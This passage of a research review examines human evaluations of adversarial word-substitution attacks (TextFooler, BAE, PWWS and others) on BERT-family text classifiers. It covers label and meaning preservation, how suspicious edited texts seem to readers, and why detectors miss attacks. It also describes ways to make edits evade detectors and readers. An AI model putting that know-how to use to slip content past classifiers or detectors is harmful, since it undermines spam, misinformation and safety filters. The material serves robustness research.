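Most attack papers used far fewer human judges. Of the 15 that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, eight used two to six judges and three used none.

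### A survey of nine attacks

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran an independent survey with 378 participants. They recruited 178 through LinkedIn, universities and similar channels, and the rest were paid workers. The texts were film and service reviews of up to 50 words that nine word-substitution attacks had edited to fool a DistilBERT classifier. The researchers deliberately mixed lightly edited texts with texts in which up to 40% of the words had changed, so their averages may differ from those for an attack's ordinary output.

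In the first part, each participant read five adversarial texts and five originals, one at a time, and never saw two versions of the same text. They labelled each text "positive" or "negative", judged its grammar and clarity, and decided whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Participants later saw four more adversarial texts beside their originals and rated how well each preserved the original's meaning.

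| Attack | Given the dataset's label | Judged computer-altered | Clarity (1–4) | Meaning kept (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 2.64 | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 2.88 | 1.70 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 2.34 | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.40 | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.26 | 2.09 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 3.06 | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.72 | 2.47 |
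| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.71 | 2.09 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.70 | 2.58 |
| All nine attacks | 71.86% | 60.33% | 2.60 | 2.11 |
| Unedited texts | 88.78% | 21.43% | 3.44 | – |

The edits lowered people's agreement with the dataset's labels by about 17 points overall, but the difference from unedited texts was not statistically significant for FGA, TextFooler, Kuleshov or IGA. Agreement was highest for IGA, even though that attack changed "amateurish" to "enthusiastic" in the TCAB benchmark. The IGA figure is based on only 88 answers.

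Much of the difference between attacks probably comes from how they choose replacement words. CLARE, like BAE, chooses words that fit the context, whereas FGA and IGA, like TextFooler, limit the distance between the embeddings of the old and new words.

Guessing between two classes would give 50%, so BAE's 55.4% could mean that it reversed many verdicts or that it made many reviews too muddled to classify. The other ratings suggest that reversal is more likely, because BAE and CLARE produced texts of above-average clarity but had the lowest scores for keeping the meaning. These are averages for each attack, and the meaning scores come from a separate part of the survey, so they don't show what happened to any particular text.

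The share of words that an attack changed had no detectable effect on whether people gave the original label. Changing one word can reverse the sentiment of a short review, while replacing many words with synonyms may not affect it. Readers' English proficiency also made little difference. Native speakers gave the dataset's label to 70.7% of the adversarial texts, and people with limited proficiency gave it to 72.4%.

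### How natural the edited texts seemed

The participants were poor at detecting adversarial texts. They caught 60% of them and wrongly flagged 21% of the unaltered texts. Robust density estimation did better against TextFooler on the short sentences of SST-2, though the texts and classifiers were different. Participants picked out only 45% of the altered words in the texts they suspected. When Dyrmishi and colleagues told them how many words had changed in another set of texts, they found 52%.

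Participants thought that a computer had altered 86.8% of the adversarial texts they rated least clear, but only 25.5% of those they rated clearest. They thought the same of 21.43% of unedited texts, so they were only slightly more suspicious of the clearest adversarial texts than of unedited ones.

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that grammar errors do not make people suspicious, but they may have read the answers the wrong way round. The questionnaire asked whether the text respected the rules of grammar, so "no" means that the reader saw errors. Participants judged 73.0% of the texts in the "no" group to be computer-altered, compared with 44.6% in the "yes" group. This suggests that people were more suspicious of texts in which they saw errors, as one would expect.

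### Edits written by people

Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, had 43 online workers attack a RoBERTa classifier by replacing single words in IMDB film reviews. The workers could see how each change affected the classifier. They were told to preserve the meaning and grammar, and they fooled the classifier on 48.8% of 170 reviews. In a practice task without those instructions, they had succeeded on 86%.

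Four automatic attacks then edited the same 170 reviews. A new group of workers rated the sentiment of every version from 1 to 5, and each text received about 3.5 ratings on average. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues treated a mean rating below 3 as negative and one above 3 as positive, and excluded 80 texts with a mean of exactly 3. The table gives the share of edited reviews that kept their original sentiment.

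| Editor | Edits that fooled the classifier | Edits that failed to fool it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 58% | 90% |
| Genetic (a variant of FGA) | 86% | 98% |
| TextFooler | 93% | only one text |
| BAE | 82% | 97% |
| SememePSO (the PSO attack) | 82% | no texts |

Successful edits lost the original sentiment more often than failed ones, and the gap was widest for people. The amount of editing does not explain this. Among BAE's texts that kept their sentiment, the failed edits had replaced 9.6% of the words and the successful ones 4.0%. The result fits the idea that searching for edits that change the prediction favours those that also change the text's meaning. But the reviews on which the attacks failed may have expressed the strongest opinions, which would make it hard for edits to change either a classifier's prediction or a reader's judgement.

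The automatic attacks kept the sentiment more often in this study than in most others, perhaps because full IMDB reviews are long. One reviewer recommended a film to people who have trouble sleeping and called it one of the "dullest" movies ever. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", which reversed the meaning of that sentence and fooled the classifier. The workers still gave the review a mean rating of 1.0, the most negative possible, because the rest of it was unchanged.

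A third group of workers rated how natural the reviews seemed. People's successful edits did not differ significantly in naturalness from those of any automatic attack. However, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues compared only reviews that had kept their sentiment, so the comparison doesn't show whether the other 42% of people's successful edits read like ordinary reviews of the opposite sentiment.

### Relabelling in two benchmarks

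Asthana and colleagues had five workers rate each of 5,581 texts from TCAB. By their count, 67.6% kept the original label, but the rate was 48% to 52% on the three sentiment datasets and about 81% on the three datasets of toxic comments.

They describe no unedited texts for comparison, but their misspelling attacks can serve as a rough substitute. On SST-2, the two attacks that had misspelled "amateurish" kept the label in only 58% and 61% of cases. A typing error rarely turns a bad review into a good one, so most of that loss probably came from other causes, such as neutral ratings counted as lost labels, careless workers and doubtful original labels. TextFooler kept the label in 43% of cases and BAE in 31%. BAE therefore kept the label 27 to 30 points less often than the misspelling attacks, and this difference better indicates how often it changed labels than its raw loss of 69%.

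The higher figure for toxic comments should also be read with caution, because Asthana and colleagues attacked only comments that were already toxic. A worker who rated every comment as toxic would have agreed with every original label. Toxic comments can also contain several insults, so they can remain toxic after an attack changes one of them. In one example, an attack changed "moron" to "moon", but the rest of the comment still called its readers fools with "no brains".

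In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) used relabelling to build a benchmark with reliable labels. They kept a text only if at least four of five trained workers gave it its original label. Only around 10% of the examples that the attacks generated ended up in the benchmark. According to the abstract, the other 90% either changed the meaning of the original text or misled the annotators.

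Software removed 60% to 80% of those examples before any annotator saw them, because they didn't fool all three classifiers or because they changed too much of the text. Of the texts that people read, about 30% to 40% failed because too few workers agreed, and 20% to 30% because the workers agreed on a different label. If both figures are shares of all the texts that people read, between 30% and 50% passed.

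The workers' disagreement suggests that many edits made a text ambiguous without clearly changing its class. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. According to the appendix of *Adversarial GLUE*, kappa was 0.74 for unedited SST-2 sentences, 0.50 for those edited by TextBugger and 0.20 for those edited by TextFooler.

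The four-of-five rule would also reject some unedited texts. Individual workers gave the correct label to 89.2% of unedited SST-2 sentences and 80.4% of unedited inference pairs from MultiNLI. If their mistakes were independent, at least four out of five workers would choose the correct label for 91% of the sentences but only 75% of the pairs. A text can also pass the rule without reading naturally. One sentence in the benchmark describes an idea as "far smaller funny than the original", where "smaller" replaced "less".

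### Why the results differ

*A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) attributes the wide range of published figures mainly to the lack of standard settings, and lists the instructions, the strictness of the raters, the use of crowdsourcing and the choice of dataset among the causes. In its own small test on sentences from financial news, people gave the original label to 59% of the texts from a new attack and 50% of those from an older one.

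The next table collects the main results. Its last two columns give the results for TextFooler and BAE where a study reports them separately.

| Study and texts | Unedited texts given the dataset's label | Edited texts given the original label | TextFooler | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, film-review sentences | Not reported | 92% | 92% | – |
| Jin and colleagues, inference | Not reported | 85% | 85% | – |
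| Li, Ji and colleagues, reviews and comments | 95.5% | 94.9% (mostly misspellings) | – | – |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues, reviews of up to 50 words | 88.8% | 71.9% | 85.9% | 55.4% |
| Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, IMDB | Not reported | 58% (edits by people); 82–93% (automatic) | 93% | 82% |
| Asthana and colleagues, SST-2 | None | 50.7% | 43% | 31% |
| Asthana and colleagues, IMDB | None | 52.4% | 41% | 45% |
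| Asthana and colleagues, toxic comments | None | 81% | 74–82% | 74–79% |
| Wang and colleagues, five tasks | 80–89% per worker | About 10% of all generated texts; perhaps 30–50% of those people read | – | – |
| *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, financial news | Not reported | 50% and 59% | – | – |

The choice of attack clearly matters. Texts altered by BAE kept their original labels less often than those altered by TextFooler in both independent surveys and on SST-2, but not on TCAB's IMDB reviews, where the comparison uses only about 45 texts per attack.

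The effect of text length is less certain. After BAE attacks, 82% of full IMDB reviews kept their label in one study and 55.4% of short reviews did in another, which suggests that longer texts keep their labels more often. But Asthana and colleagues found almost the same overall rate on IMDB's long reviews as on SST-2's short texts. The task made a larger difference in their data. Tweets in one of the toxic-comment datasets average 14 words, and 80.7% of them kept their label.

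Two studies ran the same attack, TextFooler, on the same dataset, IMDB, but it kept 93% of labels in one and 41% in the other. Asthana and colleagues counted texts with a neutral median rating as having lost their label, whereas Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues excluded texts with a neutral mean rating. The two teams also used different workers and attacked different classifiers. Without labels for unedited texts from TCAB, nobody can tell how much of the 52-point gap came from the workers.

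TextFooler's designers reported 92% on film reviews, close to the 93% and 85.9% in the two independent surveys, so their figure does not seem inflated. Generalising from designers' checks to other attacks is more misleading, because a good result for TextFooler or TextBugger does not predict the result for BAE.

Results also depend on whether researchers ask about the label or the meaning. In one contest, people judged whether adversarial texts kept their original meaning. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that only 7% of the texts produced by BeamAttack, an attack on misinformation classifiers, kept their meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) reports that 11% of another team's texts kept their meaning. One edit changed "Teck was a professional athlete" to "Teck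 was a professional maid". Because these figures measure whether meaning was preserved, they are not comparable with rates of label preservation.

Counting reversed and unclear labels separately is more informative. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) does this for claims that a language model rewrote to be more persuasive. An annotator could mark a rewritten claim as true, false or impossible to verify from the evidence. The reported rate of preserved labels, 90.22%, covers only 15 of the 23 persuasion techniques, because the researchers had dropped those that preserved 80% of labels or fewer.

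### Changed labels that readers did not suspect

Of the nine attacks in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, BAE is the most likely to have produced texts that changed class and still read normally. Participants gave 44.6% of its texts a label other than the original and did not suspect 49.4% of them.

These two figures do not show how many texts belong to both groups. Anywhere from none to all of the texts with a changed label could have aroused suspicion. If the two judgements were independent, 22% of BAE's texts would have had a new label and passed as human writing. So would about 9% of the unedited texts, because people sometimes disagree with the dataset's labels for those too. The judgements may well be related, since a muddled text is hard to classify and also looks suspicious.

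Dyrmishi and colleagues asked each participant to label a text and to say whether they suspected it. Their paper reports the two results only separately, but they released the answers along with the adversarial texts, so it should be possible to count directly how often people chose each label for texts they did and did not suspect.

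## Studies in which people judge the changed words

In other studies, researchers show people the original and edited wording together and ask whether the meaning stayed the same. This catches changes that relabelling misses, such as a different name in a review that is still positive. The answers depend heavily on how much of the text people see and exactly what they are asked.

### Ratings of whole passages

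Morris and colleagues took 100 successful attacks for each combination of attack and dataset and had ten online workers rate each one. The workers saw the original and changed passages side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and an older attack based on a genetic algorithm averaged 2.70, both below 4 ("agree"), the minimum score for passing that Morris and colleagues had proposed. The workers often disagreed, and on average the most common answer got only about five of the ten votes.

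Earlier studies often asked people how "similar" the original and altered texts were. Morris and colleagues argue that this question makes attacks seem better at preserving meaning than they are, because people call two passages similar when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ.

They also used ratings to set the thresholds of TF-adj, their stricter version of TextFooler. Workers first judged pairs of words, and their answers led to a minimum cosine similarity of 0.90 between the old and new word. With that in place, Morris and colleagues generated attacks at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had workers rate 100 from each. At 0.98, workers agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. (These sentence scores come from a version of BERT, so they are not on the same scale as TextFooler's original threshold.)

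| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TF-adj | Attack success, TextFooler | Attack success, TF-adj | TF-adj without the word threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% |
| MultiNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% |

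The word threshold accounted for most of the drop in the attack's success rate. Removing only the sentence threshold raised the success rate to between 23% and 45%, and removing only the grammar checker raised it by less than two percentage points.

Some attacks that pass these thresholds cause clear classifier errors. For example, in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", TF-adj changed "film" to "films", and BERT's prediction changed from negative to positive.

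Some of the attacks that stopped succeeding may have preserved the meaning. Hauser and colleagues object that a cut-off set where people agree on average also discards acceptable replacements with lower scores. They tried milder settings and found a flaw in TextFooler. It compares each new version of a text with the previous version instead of the original, so small changes can add up until the text's similarity to the original is well below the threshold. When they made TextFooler compare every version with the original, at the same nominal thresholds, its success rate fell from 85% to 25% on AG News and from 90% to 49% on Yelp. With thresholds of 0.8 for words and 0.9 for sentences, it fell to 8% on AG News and 11% on Yelp.

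### Ratings of single substitutions

Hauser and colleagues asked workers to judge one substitution at a time. They attacked BERT classifiers for AG News and for Yelp reviews of up to 80 words. For each of four attacks, they showed workers 100 substitutions as bare word pairs and another 100 inside 11-word fragments of text. Ten workers rated each word pair and five rated each fragment, scoring whether the meaning was preserved from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree").

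In a trial run, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning of a sentence. Hauser and colleagues therefore added a warning that two words can fit the same sentence and still mean different things. They also mixed in test pairs with obvious answers, such as "sofa" and "couch", and rejected workers who got them wrong.

| Attack | Average, words alone | Above 5, words alone | Average, in context | Above 5, in context |
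|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 22% | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 21% | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 4% | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 0% | 1.85 | 3% |

A score of 5 means only "somewhat agree", and even TextFooler's substitutions mostly scored lower. PWWS's score fell by more than a point when workers saw the context, as expected of an attack that often picks a synonym for the wrong sense of a word. BAE scored lowest, although it has the strictest sentence-similarity threshold of the four attacks.

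TextFooler's average rating was below the midpoint of the seven-point scale for words in context, but slightly above the midpoint of the five-point scale for whole passages. The datasets and workers differed, but people may also be more lenient about a changed word when they see it in a full passage.

### From one substitution to a whole text

Most attacks change several words. Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every substitution in it is valid, meaning that its average rating is at least 5. Let q be the share of substitutions that pass, and p(i) the share of successful attacks that change exactly i words. If substitutions pass or fail independently, all i of them pass with probability q × q × … × q, or qⁱ. Averaging over attacks of every length gives

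P(valid) ≈ Σᵢ p(i) · qⁱ.

For TextFooler in context, q is 0.24, so an attack is valid with probability 0.24 if it changes one word, 0.058 if it changes two, and 0.014 if it changes three. In a large set of attacks on AG News, whose texts average 44 words, TextFooler replaced 24% of the words, or about ten per text. With ten changed words, the probability of a valid attack under the formula is less than one in a million.

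Nearly all the valid attacks in this estimate must therefore have changed only one or two words. In the same large set, 11% of the attacks on AG News and 26% of those on Yelp changed that few. Hauser and colleagues estimate that about 4% of TextFooler attacks are valid, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. They base their claim that 96% to 99% of attacks do not preserve meaning on these figures.

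Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that substitutions are not independent, but argue that the estimate is, if anything, too high. Three of the attacks choose the most similar word available for the final swap, so the earlier swaps tend to be worse. Uneven chances within a text also lower the result. For example, 0.40 and 0.08 also average 0.24, but their product is 0.032, while 0.24 times 0.24 is 0.058. They also expect people to judge a sentence with several changes more harshly than the same changes seen separately.

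Differences between texts, which they do not discuss, work in the opposite direction. Suppose substitutions pass 44% of the time in half the texts, perhaps because those texts contain words with many close synonyms, and 4% of the time in the other half. The overall rate is still 24%, but two substitutions in the same text both pass with probability 0.098, and three all pass with probability 0.043. In the extreme case, where 24% of texts have only good substitutions and the rest have only bad ones, 24% of attacks are valid however many words they change. The ratings don't show which effect is larger. The estimate of q is also uncertain, because with 100 substitutions the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 33%.

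The rule that every substitution must pass probably matters more than the assumption that substitutions are independent. If 90% of substitutions were acceptable, the formula would reject 65% of texts with ten substitutions, including many with only one doubtful word. A substitution rated 4.8, well above neutral, counts as a failure. The 96% to 99% figure is therefore an estimate of how many attacks contain at least one substitution that people do not clearly accept. It is a poor measure of how much meaning a typical text loses. Asking people to rate whole texts would have avoided both assumptions.

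### Sorting the substitutions with a dictionary

Chiang and Lee used WordNet instead of human raters to sort replacements into synonyms that match the original word's sense in the sentence, synonyms of some other sense, other forms of the same word (such as "recommends" for "recommend"), antonyms, and words with none of these relations. In PWWS's attacks on news texts, they found many wrong-sense synonyms, and 3.8% of the replacements were other forms of the original word.

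They also examined lists of 30 candidate replacements from different sources. Lists of counter-fitted neighbours contained, on average, no antonyms and 1.6 other forms of the original word. BERT's lists averaged 0.06 antonyms when the original word was hidden and 0.09 when it was visible, or about one antonym in every 11 to 17 lists. Even this small number matters, because in a sentiment task an antonym is often the candidate that changes the prediction most.

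The attacks rely on similarity thresholds to remove bad replacement words. Chiang and Lee tested how well word-embedding similarity separates correct-sense synonyms from each of the other kinds of replacement. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Kind of replacement to filter out | Score |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
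| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms of another sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The last score is below 0.5 because other forms of a word are usually closer to it than its real synonyms are. Raising the threshold therefore favours swaps such as "films" for "film". TF-adj's grammar checker should catch the ungrammatical swaps, but it missed most of the wrong verb forms in a test by Chiang and Lee. They put an average of 4.37 into each of 1,039 news texts, and the checker found 0.97 errors per text.

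Sentence similarity was a poor filter for every kind of substitution. Antonyms lowered the score about as much as synonyms did. Even when Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words with random common ones, the average similarity stayed above roughly 0.80, while attacks often use thresholds of 0.85 or lower. Hauser and colleagues found that people accepted substitutions with high similarity scores more often, so the scores are somewhat informative, but not enough to make a threshold reliable.

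These results help explain why TextFooler usually keeps the label more often than BAE. TextFooler has a word-similarity check, which BAE lacks. The check removes antonyms, the replacements most likely to reverse a verdict. It still allows wrong-sense synonyms and odd word forms, which damage the meaning or the grammar but seldom turn praise into criticism.

### Meaning or label

Hauser and colleagues estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's attacks are valid, yet in two independent surveys people gave the original label to 86% and 93% of its texts. Both can be true, because a review can lose many details and keep its sentiment. TextFooler changed one film review to say that the director "fabricated a sumptuous canvas" instead of "created a beautiful canvas". People judging each changed word might well reject "fabricated", but the review still praises the film.

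A low rate of preserved meaning therefore doesn't show that any labels changed. Hauser and colleagues offer some more direct evidence by identifying the class each word is most typical of in the training data. On Yelp, 73% of the words that TextFooler removed were most typical of the review's correct class, compared with 45% of the words it inserted. For PWWS, the share fell from 75% to 34%. With two classes, words that carry no sentiment should split about evenly, so PWWS's replacements lean clearly towards the wrong class and TextFooler's only slightly. But the typical replacement from either attack occurs fewer than 20 times in the training data, so the class it seems most typical of may be due to chance.

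The right standard depends on what the classifier does. A spam filter should block an advertisement whether it offers a discount of 20% or 30%. If an edit changes that figure and the message gets through, the filter has failed, but a test that requires edits to preserve the full meaning would wrongly not count the failure. Nor would it count a detector's failure to flag the message.

In fact-checking, changing a detail can change the correct label. If an edit makes a true claim false and the classifier changes its answer to false, the classifier is right. Researchers therefore have to check whether the edit changed at least the part of the meaning that determines whether the claim is true, and people who relabel the edited claim need the evidence as well as the text.

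Relabelling doesn't help when the label is a fact about the writer. In *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) attacked a classifier that predicts whether the writer of a customer review is male or female. Editing the review can't change the writer's gender, and readers may be unable to tell what it is. Someone who edits a review to hide their gender still wants it to say the same thing, so the useful test is whether the edits preserve its meaning.

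Other uses have different requirements. Morris and colleagues point out that a plagiarised essay must stay grammatical to pass as a student's work, while people who download a pirated document may not mind obvious alterations as long as the content is intact.

### What makes readers suspicious

A fake review or phishing email also has to look genuine to its readers. Morris and colleagues showed workers a mix of original and edited film-review sentences and asked which ones a computer had altered. The workers flagged 57% of TextFooler's sentences and 19% of the originals, for an overall accuracy of 69.2%. When TF-adj made the edits, accuracy fell to 58.8%, where guessing would give 50%. TF-adj's stricter thresholds, which preserve more of the meaning, therefore also made the edits harder to notice.

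Tonni, Faustini and Dras, in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (2025), replaced the yes-or-no question with a five-point scale. A rating of 1 meant the worker was very confident that a person had written the sentence and no computer had altered it, and a rating of 5 meant the worker was very confident that a computer had altered it. Workers rated 603 film-review sentences, each in its original form and in four attacked versions, and no worker saw two versions of the same sentence.

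| Version | Average suspicion | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.05 | 17% |
| Genetic attack | 2.23 | 21% |
| TextFooler | 2.24 | 21% |
| Misspelling attack | 2.55 | 30% |
| BAE | 2.68 | 35% |

The workers were barely more suspicious of TextFooler's sentences than of the originals, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They were most suspicious of BAE's sentences, which weakens the case that BAE's label-changing texts usually pass as ordinary reviews. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, however, people suspected BAE less often than TextFooler. Tonni and colleagues say they don't know why the order differs.

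They also suggest that their results agree with that survey if every rating from 2 to 5 counts as suspicion, but the agreement is superficial. Under that rule, 71% of the attacked sentences count as suspicious, compared with 60% in the survey, but so do 61% of the originals, compared with 21% in the survey. Suspicion is also a noisy measure. When three workers rated the same sentence, all three gave the same rating in only 43 of 315 cases.

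Eleven automatic measures of similarity to the original hardly predicted suspicion, with correlations from −0.14 to 0.02. In the study of adversarial closeness, Tonni and colleagues showed workers each original film-review sentence beside TextFooler's version, with the changed words marked, and asked how different the two were. These difference ratings correlated much more strongly with the suspicion ratings, at 0.58. The weak correlations for the automatic measures may therefore be due more to the measures themselves than to any lack of connection between lost meaning and suspicion.

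Workers rated 69% of TextFooler's sentences as probably or certainly unaltered, leaving out the undecided middle rating, but only 42% as close to the original. Many edits look harmless only to readers who haven't seen the original text.

Among 1,800 customer reviews, workers rated edits that changed a name as about 0.3 points further from the original on the five-point scale than other edits. In one of these, the attack replaced the country name "china" with "porcelain", so that a customer was importing cables "from the us and porcelain". Wrong word forms and foreign words had no clear effect on the ratings, though only 22 reviews contained foreign words. All three kinds of edit together explained less than 1% of the variation in the ratings.

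Tonni and colleagues then banned these edits and attacked the 449 worst-rated reviews again. The ratings improved for 247 of them. Some of this improvement would probably have occurred without the ban, because most reviews had only one rating at first, and when ratings are noisy, the worst-rated reviews tend to get better ratings the second time.

People's suspicion ratings seem only loosely related to the outputs of automatic detectors. Tonni and colleagues trained programs to predict the ratings from features that included the outputs of two detectors, one based on local intrinsic dimension and the other on neighbours and influence functions. The best program's predictions had a correlation of 0.515 with people's ratings, but it used the text and 322 numerical features, so the result does not show how much the detectors contributed. In a separate test, a BERT model given the text and the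 neighbour-based features reached 0.272, while one given only the text reached 0.396. The two models were built differently, but there is no sign that this detector's features helped.

They also asked GPT-4 to rate the sentences and concluded from its ratings that it was better at detecting attacks than at predicting what people would suspect. It could also wrongly rate an unaltered sentence as suspicious. One reviewer had written that a film would "leave everyone else yawning with admiration", and GPT-4 rated the sentence 4 out of 5 because people don't usually yawn at what they admire.

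An attack can also use predicted suspicion to choose its words. Tonni and colleagues had TextFooler reject any edit that their best program scored above 2.5. Workers compared 23 pairs of sentences and judged the new version more human in 18 pairs and the ordinary TextFooler version more human in five. The researchers neither had people relabel the new sentences nor ran a detector on them, so a detector might still flag them easily even if they look more natural to people.

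## Relabelling the examples that a detector missed

To test directly whether a detector misses attacks because their correct labels have changed, people can relabel both the attacks it missed and the attacks it flagged. If the missed attacks have become ordinary members of the new class, people should give them the classifier's label more often than they give it to the flagged ones.

### Deflected attacks on images

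Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, carried out much of this test on images. They used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Their classifier, a capsule network, computes a vector for each class. The vector's length indicates how strongly the image belongs to the class, and its direction describes details such as the object's pose. The class with the longest vector wins, and another network redraws the image from that vector. The system flags an image as adversarial in any of three cases:

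- The redrawn image differs from the input by more than a set amount.
- A redrawing from some other class's vector comes closer to the input.
- The classifier gives the redrawn image a different class from the input.

Suppose an attack changes a photograph of a 4 too slightly for anyone to notice, and the classifier answers 3. The redrawn image is then often blurry or still looks like a 4, so at least one of the three checks usually catches the attack. One way to pass all three is to make the photograph look like a 3.

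Qin and colleagues call an attack "deflected" when its image looks to people like the attacker's target class. They count this as a success for the defence because the classifier then gives the answer a person would give. If the target class is the digit 3, for example, the attacker has gained little over submitting a real photograph of a 3.

The main attack in their experiments, PGD, repeatedly nudges the pixels towards the target class while keeping every change below a limit. At a low false positive rate, fewer than 10% of PGD attempts on SVHN and about 22% on CIFAR-10 both fooled the classifier and escaped detection. A version of PGD designed to pass the three checks as well succeeded in 28.9% of attempts on CIFAR-10, at a false positive rate of 5%. Two earlier detectors let through 97.8% and 98.4% of attacks designed to evade them.

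Much of that improvement came from the classifier, because only 46.8% of the attempts to evade the detector fooled the classifier. The detector missed about 62% (28.9/46.8) of the attempts that did. Attacks on the systems with the earlier detectors almost always fooled the classifier, so their figures measure detection alone.

### What people saw in the undetected images

For the human study, online workers labelled 1,500 SVHN images with a digit from 0 to 9, with five workers per image. The images were unaltered photographs, undetected attacks on the capsule network, and successful PGD attacks on an ordinary network with no detector. The attacks were either white-box (the attacker could see inside the network) or black-box (the attacker built the images against a substitute network, hoping they would also work on the real one).

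People gave the attacker's target label to 69.7% of the undetected black-box attacks on the capsule network, but to only 14.3% of the black-box attacks on the ordinary network. Undetected white-box attacks looked like the target class less often than black-box ones.

Qin and colleagues don't make clear what the 69.7% is a share of. Their description of the method suggests that they first discarded every image on which the five workers disagreed, but their conclusion treats the figure as a share of all the undetected black-box attacks. If they did discard those images, and the workers agreed on only half of the whole group, then all five workers chose the target class for only about 35% of the undetected attacks.

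A bigger problem is that nobody relabelled the attacks that the detector flagged. Attacks on the ordinary network are a poor substitute for them, because that network differs from the capsule network in design and training as well as in having no detector. Attacks that fool the capsule network may tend to look like the target class whether or not the detector catches them.

The black-box results give some reason to suspect this. Only 28.7% of black-box PGD attacks on SVHN fooled the capsule network, and 37.0% of those designed to evade the detector did. Almost any good network should classify an image that really shows a 3 as a 3, but an image that exploits a quirk of the substitute network may not fool other networks. Selecting the attacks that transferred would therefore favour images whose digit had really changed, even before detection.

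The study shows that a large share of a detector's misses can be real changes of class, but not that these changes caused the misses. On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues ran no human study and printed one deflected image per class, made with about three times the usual limit on pixel changes. They concede that attacked images from this dataset do not reliably resemble the target class, although they are much harder to identify than clean images.

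### The nearest studies of text

No published study appears to have compared human labels for the attacked texts that a detector flagged with labels for those it missed. *TextShield* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) comes close. Its system detects an attack from how sensitive the prediction is to each word, then replaces the most sensitive words with common synonyms and runs the classifier again. Shen, Zhang and colleagues noted that most work on defences ignores whether an attack changes a text's true label, so they checked 200 adversarial sentences by hand and scored several defences on them. They judged the true label unchanged in 93.0% of TextFooler's sentences, 94.3% of IGA's, 95.0% of PWWS's and 96.4% of a genetic attack's.

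If those figures are right, changed labels can explain few misses. If a detector misses 20% of TextFooler's attacks, changed labels could account for at most 7 of those 20 percentage points. But Shen and colleagues did the checking themselves, and they don't report labels for unedited sentences or how the changed labels divided between flagged and missed sentences. Other surveys of unselected attacks also found much lower rates.

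The workers in *RedHerring Attack* (2025) saw a detector's verdict and the classifier's label, and had to decide whether someone had modified the text. They did not say which class the text belonged to, and they could not have judged this independently after seeing the classifier's label.

### A test for text

An adequate experiment would need at least three groups of texts: attacks that the detector flagged, attacks that it missed, and clean texts as a baseline. Short film reviews would be a good choice, since detectors miss many attacks on them. The researchers should set the detector's cut-off before collecting any labels.

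The flagged and missed groups should contain the same mixture of attacks, text lengths and original classes. The BAE attack, for instance, often changes the label and is often hard to detect. A missed group with more BAE texts would therefore contain more changed labels, even if the detector were equally likely to miss a BAE text whether or not its label had changed.

Besides the usual precautions of relabelling studies, raters shouldn't know the classifier's or the detector's output. They should be able to answer "positive", "negative" or "neither", and if they choose "neither", say whether the review is balanced or makes no sense. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) includes such an option in its mathematics, as a "garbage class" for inputs that nobody can label. After choosing a label, raters could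 say whether they think a computer altered the text, which would show whether the label-changing texts also read naturally.

If raters gave the classifier's label to more of the missed texts than of the flagged ones, and found the missed texts natural, that would support the explanation. If they chose "makes no sense" more often for the missed texts, the detector would be overlooking damaged writing. Similar answers for both groups would suggest that the detector misses attacks for reasons unrelated to their labels.

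The experiment doesn't need to be large. With about 150 texts in each group, it has the usual 80% chance of finding a difference between a rate of 40% among the examples the detector missed and 25% among those it caught.

Even that difference would explain only some of the misses. Suppose the detector misses 34% of attacks, about the share of TextFooler's attacks that density estimation missed on SST-2. Among all attacks, 0.34 × 0.40 = 13.6% are missed texts with a changed label, and 0.66 × 0.25 = 16.5% are flagged texts with a changed label. The detector therefore misses 13.6/30.1, or 45%, of the texts whose label changed and 20.4/69.9, or 29%, of the texts whose label stayed the same. Removing every text with a changed label would lower the miss rate only from 34% to 29%.

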